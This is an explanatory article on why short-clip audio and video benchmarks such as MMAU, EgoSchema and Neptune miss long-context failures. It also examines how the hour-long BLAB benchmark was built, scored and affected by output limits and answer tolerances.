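# Why short-clip benchmarks miss long-context failures in AI models, and how benchmarks from hour-long recordings are built

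## What short-clip benchmarks measure and why they stop at 30 seconds

An audio-language model takes a sound recording and a written question, and responds in text. The recording may contain speech, music, everyday noise or a mixture, and the question may range from identifying an instrument to explaining why the second speaker sounds annoyed. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of recordings, questions and correct answers. Most are short-clip benchmarks, whose recordings last about 30 seconds or less.

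Meetings, lectures, podcasts and earnings calls often last an hour. To answer a question about one of them, a model may have to find a remark among thousands of others, or connect something from the first few minutes with something near the end. A test made of ten-second clips gives little evidence of whether a model can do either. The 30-second limit started as a training choice in one speech recognition system, carried over into the models that reused that system, and then shaped the tests that people wrote for those models.

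### How a model turns sound into tokens

Language models process sequences of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Audio isn't already divided into words, so a converter has to process it before the language model can use it. Qwen2-Audio, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024, has a typical design. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it converts audio.

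The software first resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements per second. It then slides a 25-millisecond window along the signal in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in 128 frequency bands at each step. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with 100 columns for each second of sound. A neural network called the audio encoder turns the columns into half as many vectors, and a pooling layer halves the number again, leaving 25 vectors per second that each cover about 40 milliseconds. Each vector takes one place in the language model's input, so it counts as one token.

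The language model receives these audio tokens together with the written question and produces its answer one text token at a time. In training, Chu and colleagues maximize the probability

P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, Encoder(a)),

where a is the audio, xₜ is the next text token and x₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it. The recording reaches the answer only through Encoder(a). If the encoder drops a detail, or never receives the part of the recording that contains it, the language model can only guess.

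### Where the 30 seconds came from

Qwen2-Audio's encoder started from the weights of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed internet audio (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). They cut every file into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the words spoken in it. Whisper therefore "cannot consume longer audio inputs at once". They noted that this hardly matters for most academic datasets, which consist of short utterances, but causes trouble in applications with recordings that last minutes or hours. For these, they transcribed one 30-second segment at a time, using the timestamps in the output to decide where the next segment should begin.

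This works well for transcription, because the words at minute 40 depend mostly on the sound at minute 40, but it has limits even there. Early versions of Whisper tended to write plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking. Many of the training transcripts included speakers' names, which can rarely be worked out from the most recent 30 seconds of audio. Radford and colleagues stopped the model from writing these names by briefly training it on transcripts without them.

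Models that reused such encoders kept the same input window. Before testing models on hour-long recordings, Ahia, Bartelds and colleagues (2025) surveyed existing ones in *BLAB*. They found that almost all open-weight audio-language models, whose parameters anyone can download, could process 30 seconds or less, and they attributed this to encoder training setups that cut off longer audio. Benchmark makers then designed tests to fit this limit. For *MMAR*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told question writers to keep clips under 30 seconds because most models at the time required it.

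### What an hour costs, and which models now accept one

At 25 tokens per second, a 30-second clip becomes 750 tokens and an hour becomes 90,000, or 120 times as many. The computation grows faster than that. These models rely on attention, an operation that computes a score for every pair of tokens to decide how much each should draw on the other. For 750 tokens there are 562,500 pairs. For 90,000 there are 8.1 billion, which is 120² or 14,400 times as many. He, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *AudioMarathon*, a benchmark of recordings up to five minutes long, name this quadratic growth as a main obstacle to long audio, alongside the difficulty of modeling long-range dependencies. (The 14,400 applies to full pairwise attention only. Most of the network's other work grows in step with the number of tokens.)

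Developers have found ways to reduce the computation. The model in *Voxtral* (2025) still uses a Whisper encoder, but runs it on each 30-second chunk separately and joins the outputs into one long sequence. The encoder's attention then takes 120 times as much computation for an hour of audio as for a 30-second clip, instead of 14,400 times. But the encoder restarts its position count with every chunk, so two identical chunks half an hour apart produce identical vectors. To answer a question about which came first, the language model has to use their order in the sequence.

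*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that compresses audio further, to 6.25 tokens per second. At that rate, an hour takes 22,500 tokens and ten hours take 225,000, which fits in the model's 256,000-token context window (the largest input it can take at once). Each token represents 160 milliseconds of sound, four times as much as in Qwen2-Audio. The team also inserts written timestamps into the audio sequence at random intervals to improve how well the model tracks time.

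So the 30-second limit no longer applies to the leading models. Qwen3.5-Omni accepts more than ten hours of audio. According to Ahia and colleagues, Google's Gemini models already accepted 9.5 hours in spring 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted only about 8 minutes. Smaller open-weight models also accept longer audio than before, though several still accept less than an hour. *MuLA-Bench* (2026) lists native limits of about 55 minutes for MOSS-Audio, 40 for Qwen3-Omni and 30 for Audio Flamingo Next. In a test with hour-long recordings, these models never receive the last part of each recording, so any question about that part measures the input limit.

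### The short-clip benchmarks

Four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 come up throughout this literature. *AIR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses clips from existing datasets. It has about 19,000 multiple-choice questions covering 19 tasks, such as recognizing an emotion or an instrument, and some 2,000 open-ended questions. For part of the test, the researchers overlaid two clips at different volumes and start times and recorded which was louder and which came first. *AudioBench* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) combines 26 datasets for 8 tasks, from transcription to accent recognition. *MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi and colleagues, 2024) has 10,000 expert-written questions that together test 27 skills, including tracking who plays which role in a conversation and spotting a shift in emotion. *MMAR* has only 1,000 questions, but each requires several steps of reasoning, and some require graduate-level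 knowledge.

He and colleagues compiled the average clip lengths:

| Benchmark | Questions or samples | Average clip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMAU | 10,000 | 10.1 seconds |
| AudioBench | over 100,000 | 14.0 seconds |
| MMAR | 1,000 | 19.4 seconds |
| AIR-Bench | about 21,000 | 35.2 seconds |

AIR-Bench goes slightly over 30 seconds. AudioBench's average length obscures three datasets of full-length talks and earnings calls, whose recordings average from 13 minutes to nearly an hour. These datasets make up only 180 of the samples but about 40% of the total hours. On their transcription task, Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate (roughly, the share of words it got wrong or left out) of 98.7% on one set of earnings calls, compared with 3.2% on clean short utterances. A pipeline that transcribed with Whisper and passed the text to a language model had an error rate of 11.8% on the same calls.

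That 98.7% error rate may reflect transcripts that stopped early rather than a failure of long-range understanding. The calls last about 3,200 seconds on average, so a model that transcribed the first 30 seconds perfectly and then stopped would have an error rate of about 99%. For the talks, which average 800 seconds, the same calculation gives about 96%, and the measured rate was 95.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models struggled because developers had fine-tuned them on audio of limited length. They also cut long files into chunks for models that could not take them whole, so truncation is only an inference from how closely the numbers match.

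### Rising scores, and what they reflect

When MMAU appeared in October 2024, the best model, Gemini Pro 1.5, answered 52.97% of the questions correctly. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) lists scores between 76% and 78% on MMAU's 1,000-question subset for several 2025 models, including Qwen3-Omni, Step-Audio-2 and Amazon's Nova 2 Omni. By April 2026, the Qwen Team was reporting 82.2% for Qwen3.5-Omni and 81.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The predecessor of Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime is listed at 82.21% in a September paper (*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*, 2026), so top scores have been fairly flat. Scores on MMAR rose faster. The best open-source model scored below 60% in May 2025, and eleven months later Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached 83.7%.

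*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on these benchmarks rose from around 50% to over 80% within a year of publication, and that the leading models are now only a few points apart. For MMAU, the rise took about 18 months from the first version of its paper, but *LongAudioSpan* cites it as a 2025 publication, which shortens the gap. These tests have little room left to separate the best models.

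Models can also earn much of their score without hearing the audio. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on MMAU, MMAR and *MMAU-Pro* (2025), a successor to MMAU that includes clips of up to 8–10 minutes. They then measured a question-only baseline by giving the models just the questions and answer options. Average accuracy on MMAU fell from 68.6% to 44.6%, so the models kept 65% of their score. They kept 60.5% on MMAR and 72% on MMAU-Pro. Some questions can be answered from their wording, such as an MMAU question about the source of a "moo sound".

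Those percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because random guessing scores about 25%. With chance subtracted from both scores, the models still kept a lot of their above-chance accuracy without sound: about 45% on MMAU, 29% on MMAR and 42% on MMAU-Pro.

Foo and colleagues also checked how much of the audio the remaining questions need. They cut each clip into two to five equal pieces, depending on the run, and asked the question separately for each piece. Of the items a model got right with audio and wrong without it, only 3.0–4.2% were answered wrong on every piece, and they conclude that very few questions need the whole clip. This figure is probably too low. An item counts as solvable from a fragment if any piece produces the right answer, and a model guessing among four options would be right at least once in five tries 76% of the time.

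Their average over half-clips is better evidence because it doesn't accumulate lucky guesses. On MMAU, using only half the audio lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 64.6% for music, from 72.8% to 68.3% for environmental sound, and from 67.2% to 57.5% for speech. Half of an average MMAU clip is about five seconds, so five seconds of sound is enough for most of what the benchmark measures, though speech depends most on the rest of the clip.

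STAR-Bench, a benchmark of reasoning about sound in space and time, includes an experiment that replaced recordings with machine-written captions. *AuDiR* (2026) reports that when models answered from captions alone, their scores fell by only 5.9% on MMAU and 9.0% on MMAR, compared with 31.5% and 35.2% on STAR-Bench's own items. A model can therefore do well on MMAU and MMAR, the older benchmarks, if it gets the gist of a clip.

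### What a short clip leaves untested

Some definitions help here. The evidence for a question is whatever parts of the recording its answer depends on. The evidence span is the time from the first piece of evidence to the last. A long-range dependency is a link between distant moments that a model must combine to reach the answer. People often run these together with the length of the recording, but they vary independently, as some invented questions about a 60-minute meeting show:

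| Question | Position of the evidence | Evidence span |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which city does the chair mention in the welcome? | minute 1 | a few seconds |
| Which city does the chair mention in the farewell? | minute 59 | a few seconds |
| Is the final budget higher than the first proposal? | minutes 4 and 56 | 52 minutes |
| How many times does someone laugh? | anywhere | up to 60 minutes |

The recording is equally long in every row, but only the budget question has a long-range dependency in the ordinary sense. The laughter question requires attention to the whole hour, but a listener can judge each laugh on its own and keep a tally. The total length of the excerpts a person must check, which video researchers call a temporal certificate, is a separate quantity. For the budget question, it could be 20 seconds even though the excerpts span 52 minutes.

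In a 30-second clip all these quantities are small, so the test cannot separate their effects. It also does little to test search, because a ten-second remark takes up a third of the clip. In an hour-long recording, the same remark is 250 tokens out of 90,000, or under 0.3%, and everything else is a possible distraction. A short clip also doesn't test whether a model retains information over time. In the budget example, the first figure has to remain usable across 78,000 tokens of other talk. To combine distant moments, a model has to find the relevant information, retain it, and compare it correctly, so a wrong answer to the budget question could come from a failure at any of these three steps. It could also come from mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty", an error unrelated to length.

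Small errors can also accumulate over a long recording. Suppose a model answers a counting question about an hour of material by processing 120 separate 30-second windows, and the total is right only if every window is right. If the errors are independent, a model with 95% accuracy per window gets the full count right with probability 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. At 99% per window, the probability is about 30%, and it reaches 50% only at about 99.4%. The model with 95% accuracy would do well on a short-clip benchmark but almost always fail the hour-long question, even if it remembered every window's count and added them correctly.

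A model can make errors in some windows and still be marked correct, because a missed laugh in one window can cancel a false alarm in another, and some benchmarks accept answers within a range. Errors also cluster, because a noisy room or a quiet speaker affects many windows together. For the same average accuracy per window, this clustering makes a perfect run more likely than if errors were independent.

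## EgoSchema: measuring how much of a video a question needs

*EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshulakov and Malik, 2023) introduced the temporal certificate alongside a benchmark of questions about three-minute video clips. The paper argued that a video's length is a poor guide to how much of it a task requires, and that some long-video datasets set tasks that require only a short part of each video.

EgoSchema discusses the MAD dataset, in which a model gets a sentence describing a moment in a film and has to find that moment. The films average 110 minutes and the moments 4.1 seconds, about 0.06% of the running time. The model has to search nearly two hours of footage, but once the right four seconds have been cut out, a person can check them against the sentence without seeing the rest of the film, so the task doesn't require connecting one scene with another.

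### What counts as a certificate

A temporal certificate is the smallest set of excerpts that would convince a person that the marked answer is correct, without watching anything else. (The term comes from computational complexity theory, where a certificate is evidence that makes a solution easy to check, however hard it was to find.) If the excerpts run from s₁ to e₁, from s₂ to e₂ and so on up to eₙ, then

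certificate length = (e₁ − s₁) + (e₂ − s₂) + … + (eₙ − sₙ),

whereas the evidence span, which includes the gaps, is eₙ − s₁. (VideoOdyssey, a later benchmark, uses a continuous certificate instead, which is the length of unbroken recording a person must follow.)

Certificate length depends on a few conventions. The checker knows the dataset's rules, which can shorten the certificate a lot. In Kinetics-400, a collection of short clips that each show one of 400 actions, a fraction of a second of skiing is enough to confirm the label. A checker who didn't know that every clip has exactly one label would have to watch the whole clip to rule out the other 399. Mangalam and colleagues also set a minimum length of 0.1 seconds and merged excerpts less than five seconds apart. Merging includes the gaps between excerpts, so it can make a certificate much longer. If a checker needed a one-second glimpse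 every five seconds throughout a three-minute clip, the glimpses would total 36 seconds, but the certificate would be 176 seconds.

Across 15 datasets, certificate length was only weakly related to clip length. EgoSchema proposes calling a video task short if its certificate is around 1 second, long-form at around 10 seconds and very long-form at around 100. On this scale, MAD, which uses feature films, falls between short and long-form.

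### How the team built the benchmark

The clips come from Ego4D, a collection of 3,670 hours of everyday activity filmed with wearable cameras. Human narrators had already watched this footage, pausing repeatedly to write timestamped sentences about what the camera wearer was doing. Mangalam and colleagues took non-overlapping three-minute clips with at least 30 of these sentences each. They settled on these numbers because one-minute clips with denser narration would have been too short, and three-minute clips with half as much narration might not have contained enough material for good questions.

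GPT-4, Bard and Claude then wrote the questions from the narrations, without seeing the video. For each clip, a model wrote three questions in one call, then a correct answer and four wrong answers to each question in a second call. The prompts specified questions that require summarizing or comparing long parts of the video, and prohibited "When" and "How many" questions. In one example, the narrations describe the camera wearer and a woman putting away groceries, hanging up cloths and moving a bin while a dog wanders in and out. The question is which task their actions center on, and the correct answer is tidying up. The wrong answers include caring for the dog and having a long argument.

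To remove questions that a model could answer without the narrations, the team gave a language model only the question and options, and discarded every question it got right. With five options, random guessing alone would remove about a fifth of the good questions, but the team accepted this loss because it had plenty left.

Employees of a data-labeling company then checked the remaining questions against the video. They rejected a question if the marked answer was wrong, if another option was just as good, or if the certificate added up to less than 30 seconds. Only one question in four or five passed this round, and more than 97% of those passed a second round of checks. The checkers also had instructions to reject questions about how often something happens, on the grounds that they are boring. This exclusion is odd for a benchmark of long certificates, because confirming that someone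 washed their hands exactly three times requires watching the entire clip.

The benchmark has 5,063 questions with five options each, covering over 250 hours of video. That total is 5,063 times three minutes, so a clip used for two questions counts twice. The team measured certificates for 100 randomly chosen questions and found a median length of about 100 seconds, a little over half the clip. This was 5.7 times as long as in the dataset with the next-longest certificates.

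### Choosing an answer takes less than confirming it

The best of the four video models in the original evaluation, InternVideo, scored 32.1% with 90 frames, while random guessing would score 20%. mPLUG-Owl scored 27.0% with one frame, 31.1% with five and 20.0% with thirty. Its developers had trained it on single images, so the drop at thirty frames probably reflects difficulty handling many images at once more than difficulty with long videos.

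People scored about 76% when they watched the clip before reading the question, and 75% when they had no restrictions. The 76% is based on 100 questions, covering five hours of clips. If each question was answered once, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way, so the roughly one-point difference between the two conditions means little. Some wrong answers may also come from faulty questions, since Mangalam and colleagues expected a small number of errors to remain.

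In another condition, people had less than a minute per question, including the time to read it and its five options. That is less time than it takes to watch the median certificate at normal speed. They still scored 67.0%, which is about 85% of the accuracy of people without constraints, after subtracting chance from both scores.

This is probably because a certificate measures how much of a clip people need to see to be convinced of an answer, while people taking the test only have to choose one. In the grocery example, being sure that tidying is the main activity requires watching most of the clip, because the second half could be about something else. But someone who sees a single frame of a carton going into a cabinet will pick "tidying up" over "caring for the dog", and be right. The evidence for a clip's general theme is spread throughout the clip, and most of that evidence is redundant.

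### Later scores, and what models need to reach them

Scores rose quickly. In March 2024, *VideoAgent* (2024) reported 54.1% for a system that used only 8.4 frames per video on average. Three months later, *HCQA @ Ego4D EgoSchema Challenge 2024* (2024) described the entry that won a public competition with 75%. In 2025, *HCQA-1.5 @ Ego4D EgoSchema Challenge 2025* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reported that a score of 77% took only third place.

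The 2024 winner was a pipeline that captioned short windows of the video, then had a language model answer from the combined captions. This suits EgoSchema well because the models that wrote its questions also had only a list of sentences to work from, so a similar list contains most of what a question can be about.

Language models can also do surprisingly well without a description of the video. *A Simple Recipe for Contrastively Pre-training Video-First Encoders Beyond 16 Frames* (2023) reports that a language model given only the questions and options scored 33.2% on the full benchmark, higher than any video model in the original evaluation. The questions had already been filtered to remove those a language model could guess from the text alone, but such a filter removes only the questions that one model guesses correctly, and other models can pick up on different cues.

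Two later papers varied how much of the video a model received. Plizzari, Tonioni and colleagues (2025), in *Omnia de EgoTempo*, tested a Gemini Flash model on 500 of the questions, and *Video-Index* (2026) tested EgoSchema as part of a search for shortcuts in existing video benchmarks:

| Input | Plizzari and colleagues | *Video-Index* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and options only | 31.3% | 36% |
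| One frame from the middle | 50.6% | 59% |
| 18 frames (one every 10 seconds) | 69.8% | – |
| 128 frames | – | 78% |
| 180 frames (one per second) | 70.5% | – |

With chance subtracted, single-frame accuracy is 61% of full-video accuracy in the first column and 67% in the second. Plizzari and colleagues' conclusion that half the questions don't require looking at the video is too strong, because some of those correct answers are guesses. If the model guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer, a score of 50.6% would mean that it could answer about 38% of the questions.

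Eighteen evenly spaced frames still cover the whole three minutes, so the 18-frame result shows that a model can do without fine detail, but not that it can do without most of the clip. The single-frame result is better evidence about long-range dependencies, because a frame from the middle contains nothing from the beginning or end. The survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) similarly concludes that leading models may combine information over time less than their EgoSchema scores suggest.

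On other benchmarks, scores depend more on how many frames the model sees. *Video-Index* reports scores on LongVideoBench, whose videos average nearly eight minutes, of 37% without video, 39% with one frame and 63% with 128 frames. Plizzari and colleagues built another benchmark, EgoTempo, from clips that average 45 seconds. The Gemini model scored 9.2% on it with one frame, 19.0% with one frame every 10 seconds and 39.1% with one per second. The single-frame score is low partly because the team removed questions that Gemini could answer from one frame, and because there are no answer options to guess from. But the score doubles between the last two conditions, while EgoSchema's rises by less than a point. So a test made from clips a quarter as long as EgoSchema's can depend more on following events over time. This applies Mangalam and colleagues' original argument to their own benchmark.

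EgoSchema also no longer separates strong models from weaker ones. *Molmo2* (2026) lists 75.6% for GPT-5, 73.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. On LVBench, which uses much longer videos, Gemini 3 Pro scores 77.0%, GPT-5 65.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50.5% in the same table. The scores come from several sources with different set-ups, but those differences probably don't explain so large a reversal. *EgoTools* (Tian, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.6% on EgoSchema for a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL using 64 frames, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's score.

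### Neptune's objections and its model-based certificate

In *Neptune*, Nagrani, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a benchmark of 3,268 questions about online videos up to 15 minutes long and proposed a different way to measure certificates. They objected that the original measure is subjective, requires expert annotators, and ignores the time and effort needed to find the relevant excerpts.

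Mangalam and colleagues deliberately left search out of the certificate to separate finding an excerpt from understanding it, so that a task like MAD's would not count as long-form understanding. But search is what makes MAD hard, and leaving it out is a serious omission for hour-long recordings. The complaint about subjectivity is also partly justified. When a fact needs checking in several places, the instructions let the annotator decide how much footage to include, and most of EgoSchema's questions are about the clip as a whole.

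The alternative replaces the human checker with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model receives the question, the options and a short clip from the middle of the video. If it answers wrongly, the researchers try again with wider clips and different frame rates until it gets the answer right. They use two more runs with different random seeds to check that the correct answer wasn't luck, and then record the number of frames. For 129 questions from each benchmark, the averages were:

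| | EgoSchema | Neptune |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frames needed | 1.6 | 5.39 |
| Clip length needed | 9.07 seconds | 21.22 seconds |
| Effort score | 0.19 | 0.47 |

If every attempt used at least one frame, an average of 1.6 means that a single frame was enough for at least 40% of the EgoSchema questions. This fits the single-frame scores above. The human median of 100 seconds could still be right, because it measures how much video a person needs to watch to be convinced that an answer is correct, while Gemini only had to choose the correct option.

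The effort score is meant to capture the search that human certificates leave out. It is the largest number of frames that led to a wrong answer divided by the smallest number that led to a correct one, so it depends on how quickly the researchers add frames. If they doubled the number each time, a question that the model missed with one frame and got right with two would score 0.5, as would one it missed with 64 and got right with 128. The average would then mostly reflect how often the first attempt failed.

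The other two measures depend on where the evidence is, so they reflect its distance from the middle of the video more than the difficulty of searching for it. Clips always grow outwards from the middle. If the answer lies in the first five seconds of a three-minute video, the clip has to reach at least 170 seconds before it includes any of them, though a person would need only those five seconds to confirm the answer. If the evidence is in the middle, the model finds it at once.

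It also doesn't show whether the model used the video. Three independent random guesses would all be right only 0.8% of the time, but three runs of the same model are likely to favor the same plausible-sounding option, which is often correct. Nagrani and colleagues criticize EgoSchema for strong linguistic biases and filtered the questions in their own benchmark, Neptune, to reduce them. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51.5% on Neptune from the questions and options alone, again with chance at 20%. Adding one frame from the middle of the video raised this only to 55.6%. For many questions, then, a correct answer is attributed to the first frame even though the model would have given it without the video.

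At the other extreme, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed about 31% of Neptune's questions when it had all the frames but no transcript. For a question like this, the clip can grow to the full length of the video without ever producing a certificate. (The transcript turned out to matter more than the pictures. With only the spoken words, the model scored 76.7%, compared with 69.3% from 150 frames. A benchmark for long audio that contains speech needs the same check, because a text model may be able to answer from the words without anything else in the sound.)

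A model-based certificate is cheaper than a human one, and anyone with access to the same model can repeat it. But a stronger model may need fewer frames, so the certificate for the same question can shrink. Nagrani and colleagues trained an open model to grade written answers, because a company can change a closed model at any time and make earlier results impossible to reproduce. Their certificates, however, rely on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is closed.

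## BLAB: comparing 30-second clips with hour-long recordings

Ahia and colleagues released BLAB, the Brutally Long Audio Bench, in May 2025. They collected 833 hours of Creative Commons recordings from YouTube, including interviews, podcasts and political speeches. The recordings average 51 minutes, 17 times the length of EgoSchema's clips. To measure the effect of length, they also cut excerpts of up to 30 seconds from the same material and asked the same kinds of questions about them. Models did far better on the excerpts. But shortening a recording also changes how much a model has to write and how precise its answer has to be, and these changes account for a good part of the gap.

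### Eight tasks and where their answers came from

Three of BLAB's eight tasks test temporal localization, or identifying when something happens in a recording. The model has to give start and end times for every spoken word in one task, every name of a certain kind (such as film titles) in another, and every advertisement in the third. In a fourth task, it counts the different speakers. Two more require a duration, either of the whole file or of an event such as a harmonica solo, and the last two are about emotion. Only the emotion tasks are multiple-choice. In the others, the model has to write the numbers itself, so guessing helps much less.

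| Task | Average recording | Source of the correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word localization | 57 minutes | forced alignment, with a human spot check |
| Named-entity localization | 56 minutes | Claude 3's labels on timestamped transcripts |
| Advertisement localization | 70 minutes | GPT-4's proposals, with human corrections |
| Speaker counting | 53 minutes | two listeners, and a third for disagreements |
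| Emotion ranking | 39 minutes | an emotion-recognition model, with human checks |
| Emotion reasoning | 44 minutes | one listener's questions and answers |
| Total duration | 27 minutes | the length of the file |
| Event duration | 51 minutes | one listener's measurements |

Forced alignment software uses a recording and its transcript to work out when each word begins and ends. The tool WhisperX did this for the word task and produced about 10,000 pairs of timestamps per recording. A team member checked a subset of them and corrected about 1%.

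For named entities, Claude 3 marked the names in each transcript and WhisperX supplied their times. The team used Claude 3 rather than GPT-4 because Claude 3 missed fewer names. The average recording contains 46 named entities. For advertisements, the team chose podcasts that YouTube lists as containing paid promotion and had GPT-4 search the transcripts 20 sentences at a time. GPT-4 missed some advertisements and flagged other passages by mistake, so a person checked every podcast and corrected the list, keeping 84% of the segments. A typical podcast has three advertisements of about 180 words each.

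BLAB's localization tasks are not hard for systems that transcribe the audio and then query a text model, because systems of this kind produced the reference answers. Ahia and colleagues expected such systems to find BLAB hard, since a transcript loses much of what is in the sound. But rerunning WhisperX and Claude 3 would reproduce most of the entity labels, including the mistakes. A low score on these tasks means that a model cannot do from the audio what a pipeline of older tools can do from a timestamped transcript.

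The speaker counts took more human work. Two members of the team listened to each recording in full, and a third reviewed the cases where they disagreed. For 60% of the recordings, they decided that more than one count was defensible, so any number in a small range is correct. The range generally spans no more than two speakers. The counts run from four to 80.

For emotion ranking, the team wanted moments whose emotion is audible in the voice but not obvious from the words. One model rated the sound of each speech segment for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), while GPT-4 rated its transcript. The team kept segments where the two ratings differed by more than 0.3, and two people checked them. This left 156 segments from 18 recordings. The emotion reasoning task has only 44 questions, such as which speaker in a debate shows the most consistent intensity.

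### Scores on long recordings and on excerpts

Few models accepted an hour of audio in early 2025, so the long results cover only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. The localization tasks use the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision P is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and the recall R is the share of the correct answers that the model gave. F1 is low if either of them is low. For word localization the unit is a word with the right times. For names and advertisements it is a short frame of audio, so the score measures how well the predicted intervals overlap the actual ones. Counting, duration and emotion use exact match, the share of answers that equal the correct one (or, for speakers, fall in the accepted range). For durations the team also reports a score that accepts answers within two seconds.

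BLAB-Mini, the set of excerpts, has 813 questions for five of the eight tasks. The team reused the existing timestamps for localization and relabeled the speaker counts and durations.

| Task | Measure | Flash, long | Flash, short | Pro, long | Pro, short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word localization | F1 | 1.12 | 30.22 | 0.19 | 8.61 |
| Named-entity localization | F1 | 2.97 | 45.49 | 2.14 | 49.58 |
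| Speaker counting | exact match | 8.0% | 17.5% | 8.5% | 31.0% |
| Total duration | within 2 seconds | 3.5% | 31.0% | 2.5% | 34.5% |
| Event duration | within 2 seconds | 5.0% | 36.2% | 4.0% | 29.1% |

Much of what BLAB tests is hard for models even in 30-second excerpts. Of four other models tested on parts of BLAB-Mini, the best counted the speakers correctly in 15.5% of the excerpts, and none scored above 12.1 on named entities.

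The advertisement and emotion tasks have no short version. On advertisements, Flash had an F1 of 4.93 and Pro 0.15. Three advertisements of 180 words last about three minutes, or 4% of a 70-minute podcast. A model that marked the entire podcast as one advertisement would have 4% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 8, which is higher than either model's score. Emotion reasoning had the highest scores, about 64% for Pro and 55% for Flash, but with 44 questions the gap is about four answers. Ahia and colleagues give no question-only baseline for this task, so the models may have answered some questions correctly without using the audio.

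### How much of the gap comes from length

Word localization has the lowest scores, and an output limit explains nearly all of the drop for Flash. Gemini 2.0 could write up to about 8,000 tokens in one answer. Each word took about 31 tokens in the required format, so the models gave times for only about 261 of the roughly 10,200 words in a recording. Even with perfect timestamps, this caps recall at 2.6% and F1 at 5.0. At these recordings' speaking rate, 261 words last about a minute and a half, so if the models started at the beginning, the rest of the hour affected the score almost entirely through missing answers.

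The output limit doesn't directly lower precision, which was about 24% for Flash and 3.4% for Pro on the long recordings. With an output of 261 words, those figures give an F1 of 1.2 for Flash and 0.17 for Pro, close to the reported 1.12 and 0.19. The 90 or so words in an excerpt fit easily within the limit. If Flash listed about as many words as people spoke, its precision on the excerpts was about 30%. That would mean its timestamps became somewhat less accurate on long recordings, and that the output limit caused most of the fall in F1 from 30 to 1. Pro's precision fell more in relative terms, from perhaps 9% to 3%.

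A more compact format would not have solved this. In *Encode Once, Decode Never*, An, Keung and colleagues (2026) put the length of a bare pair of start and end times at 7 to 10 tokens, so 10,200 pairs need at least 71,000 tokens.

The fixed two-second tolerance causes a different problem in the duration tasks. The excerpts for total duration average 17.6 seconds. If their lengths were spread evenly up to 30 seconds, a model that always answered "15" would be within two seconds about 17% of the time. The longest file in the full task lasts 92 minutes, so the same tolerance covers five of about 5,500 possible answers, or about 0.1%. The full task also includes a few short files, the shortest lasting 8 seconds, and most of the correct answers came from files under a minute long.

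One of the paper's own examples shows how harsh this is. The question was how long the first panelist in a podcast speaks in total, and the correct answer was 1,160 seconds. With an instruction to think step by step, Flash found two stretches of speech, added them correctly and answered 1,250. That is an error of 8%. On an 18-second event the same relative error would be 1.4 seconds and would count as correct, but here it scored zero. A tolerance proportional to the duration would have made the two sets comparable. (The instruction raised Flash's score on event duration to 6.9%. The paper compares this with a baseline of 4.0%, which is Pro's score in the main results. Flash's was 5.0%, so the gain is about four questions in 200.)

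The speaker-counting comparison is also unequal, because fewer people can speak in 30 seconds than in an hour. Ahia and colleagues don't report how many speakers the excerpts contain, but if most have between one and three, always answering "two" could come close to Pro's 31%. Exact match is also stricter for larger numbers, because a model that counts 39 of 40 speakers gets no more credit than one that counts five. The accepted ranges only slightly offset this.

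Still, counting speakers is one of the few BLAB tasks with a long-range dependency. To avoid counting someone twice, a model has to recognize a voice it last heard half an hour earlier. The models sometimes overestimated, and the team suspects they counted the same person twice when the voice appeared at two points in the recording. More often they underestimated, especially when voices overlapped. The underestimates could mean that the models cannot tell similar voices apart, which would also hurt them on short clips.

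The output limit and the two-second tolerance don't apply to named entities. A list of 46 names fits in 8,000 tokens, but Pro's F1 still fell from 49.58 to 2.14. The models' main difficulty was timing, since they detected 27% of the names in the long recordings but put them at the wrong times. With correct timing and no false names, a recall of 27% would give an F1 of about 43.

Timing errors that grow with the recording would produce this pattern. Suppose a model's timestamps run 1% slow, and a two-word name lasts two-thirds of a second. In a 30-second excerpt, the error never exceeds 0.3 seconds, so the predicted interval still overlaps the name. After the first 67 seconds of an hour-long recording, the error is longer than the name, and every later prediction scores zero. The model may still have recognized every word correctly. The task also didn't require connecting distant moments,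 because the evidence for each name lasts less than a second.

### Why models misplace events in time

In one task, An and colleagues, a group that includes BLAB's lead author, tested how accurately seven models could time human sounds such as laughter in 10-second clips. The models' average errors ranged from 1.7 to 4.5 seconds. If the events were spread evenly, always answering "five seconds" would give an average error of 2.5 seconds. Only Audio Flamingo 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than that. So models can be bad at timing even in short clips.

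They then trained Qwen2.5-Omni to write the times of words in short recordings of people reading aloud. When the training examples covered only the first 16 seconds, the model placed 97.9% of words in that range within 40 milliseconds of the correct time, but 0.0% of words between 16 and 20 seconds. They also trained a version in which a small added component scores each 40-millisecond frame of audio and ordinary code converts the best frame's position into a time, so the model doesn't have to write the time as text. This version placed 98.1% of the later words correctly. The model's internal representation of the audio therefore contained enough information to locate the words, and the first version failed at converting their positions into times that its training examples hadn't included.

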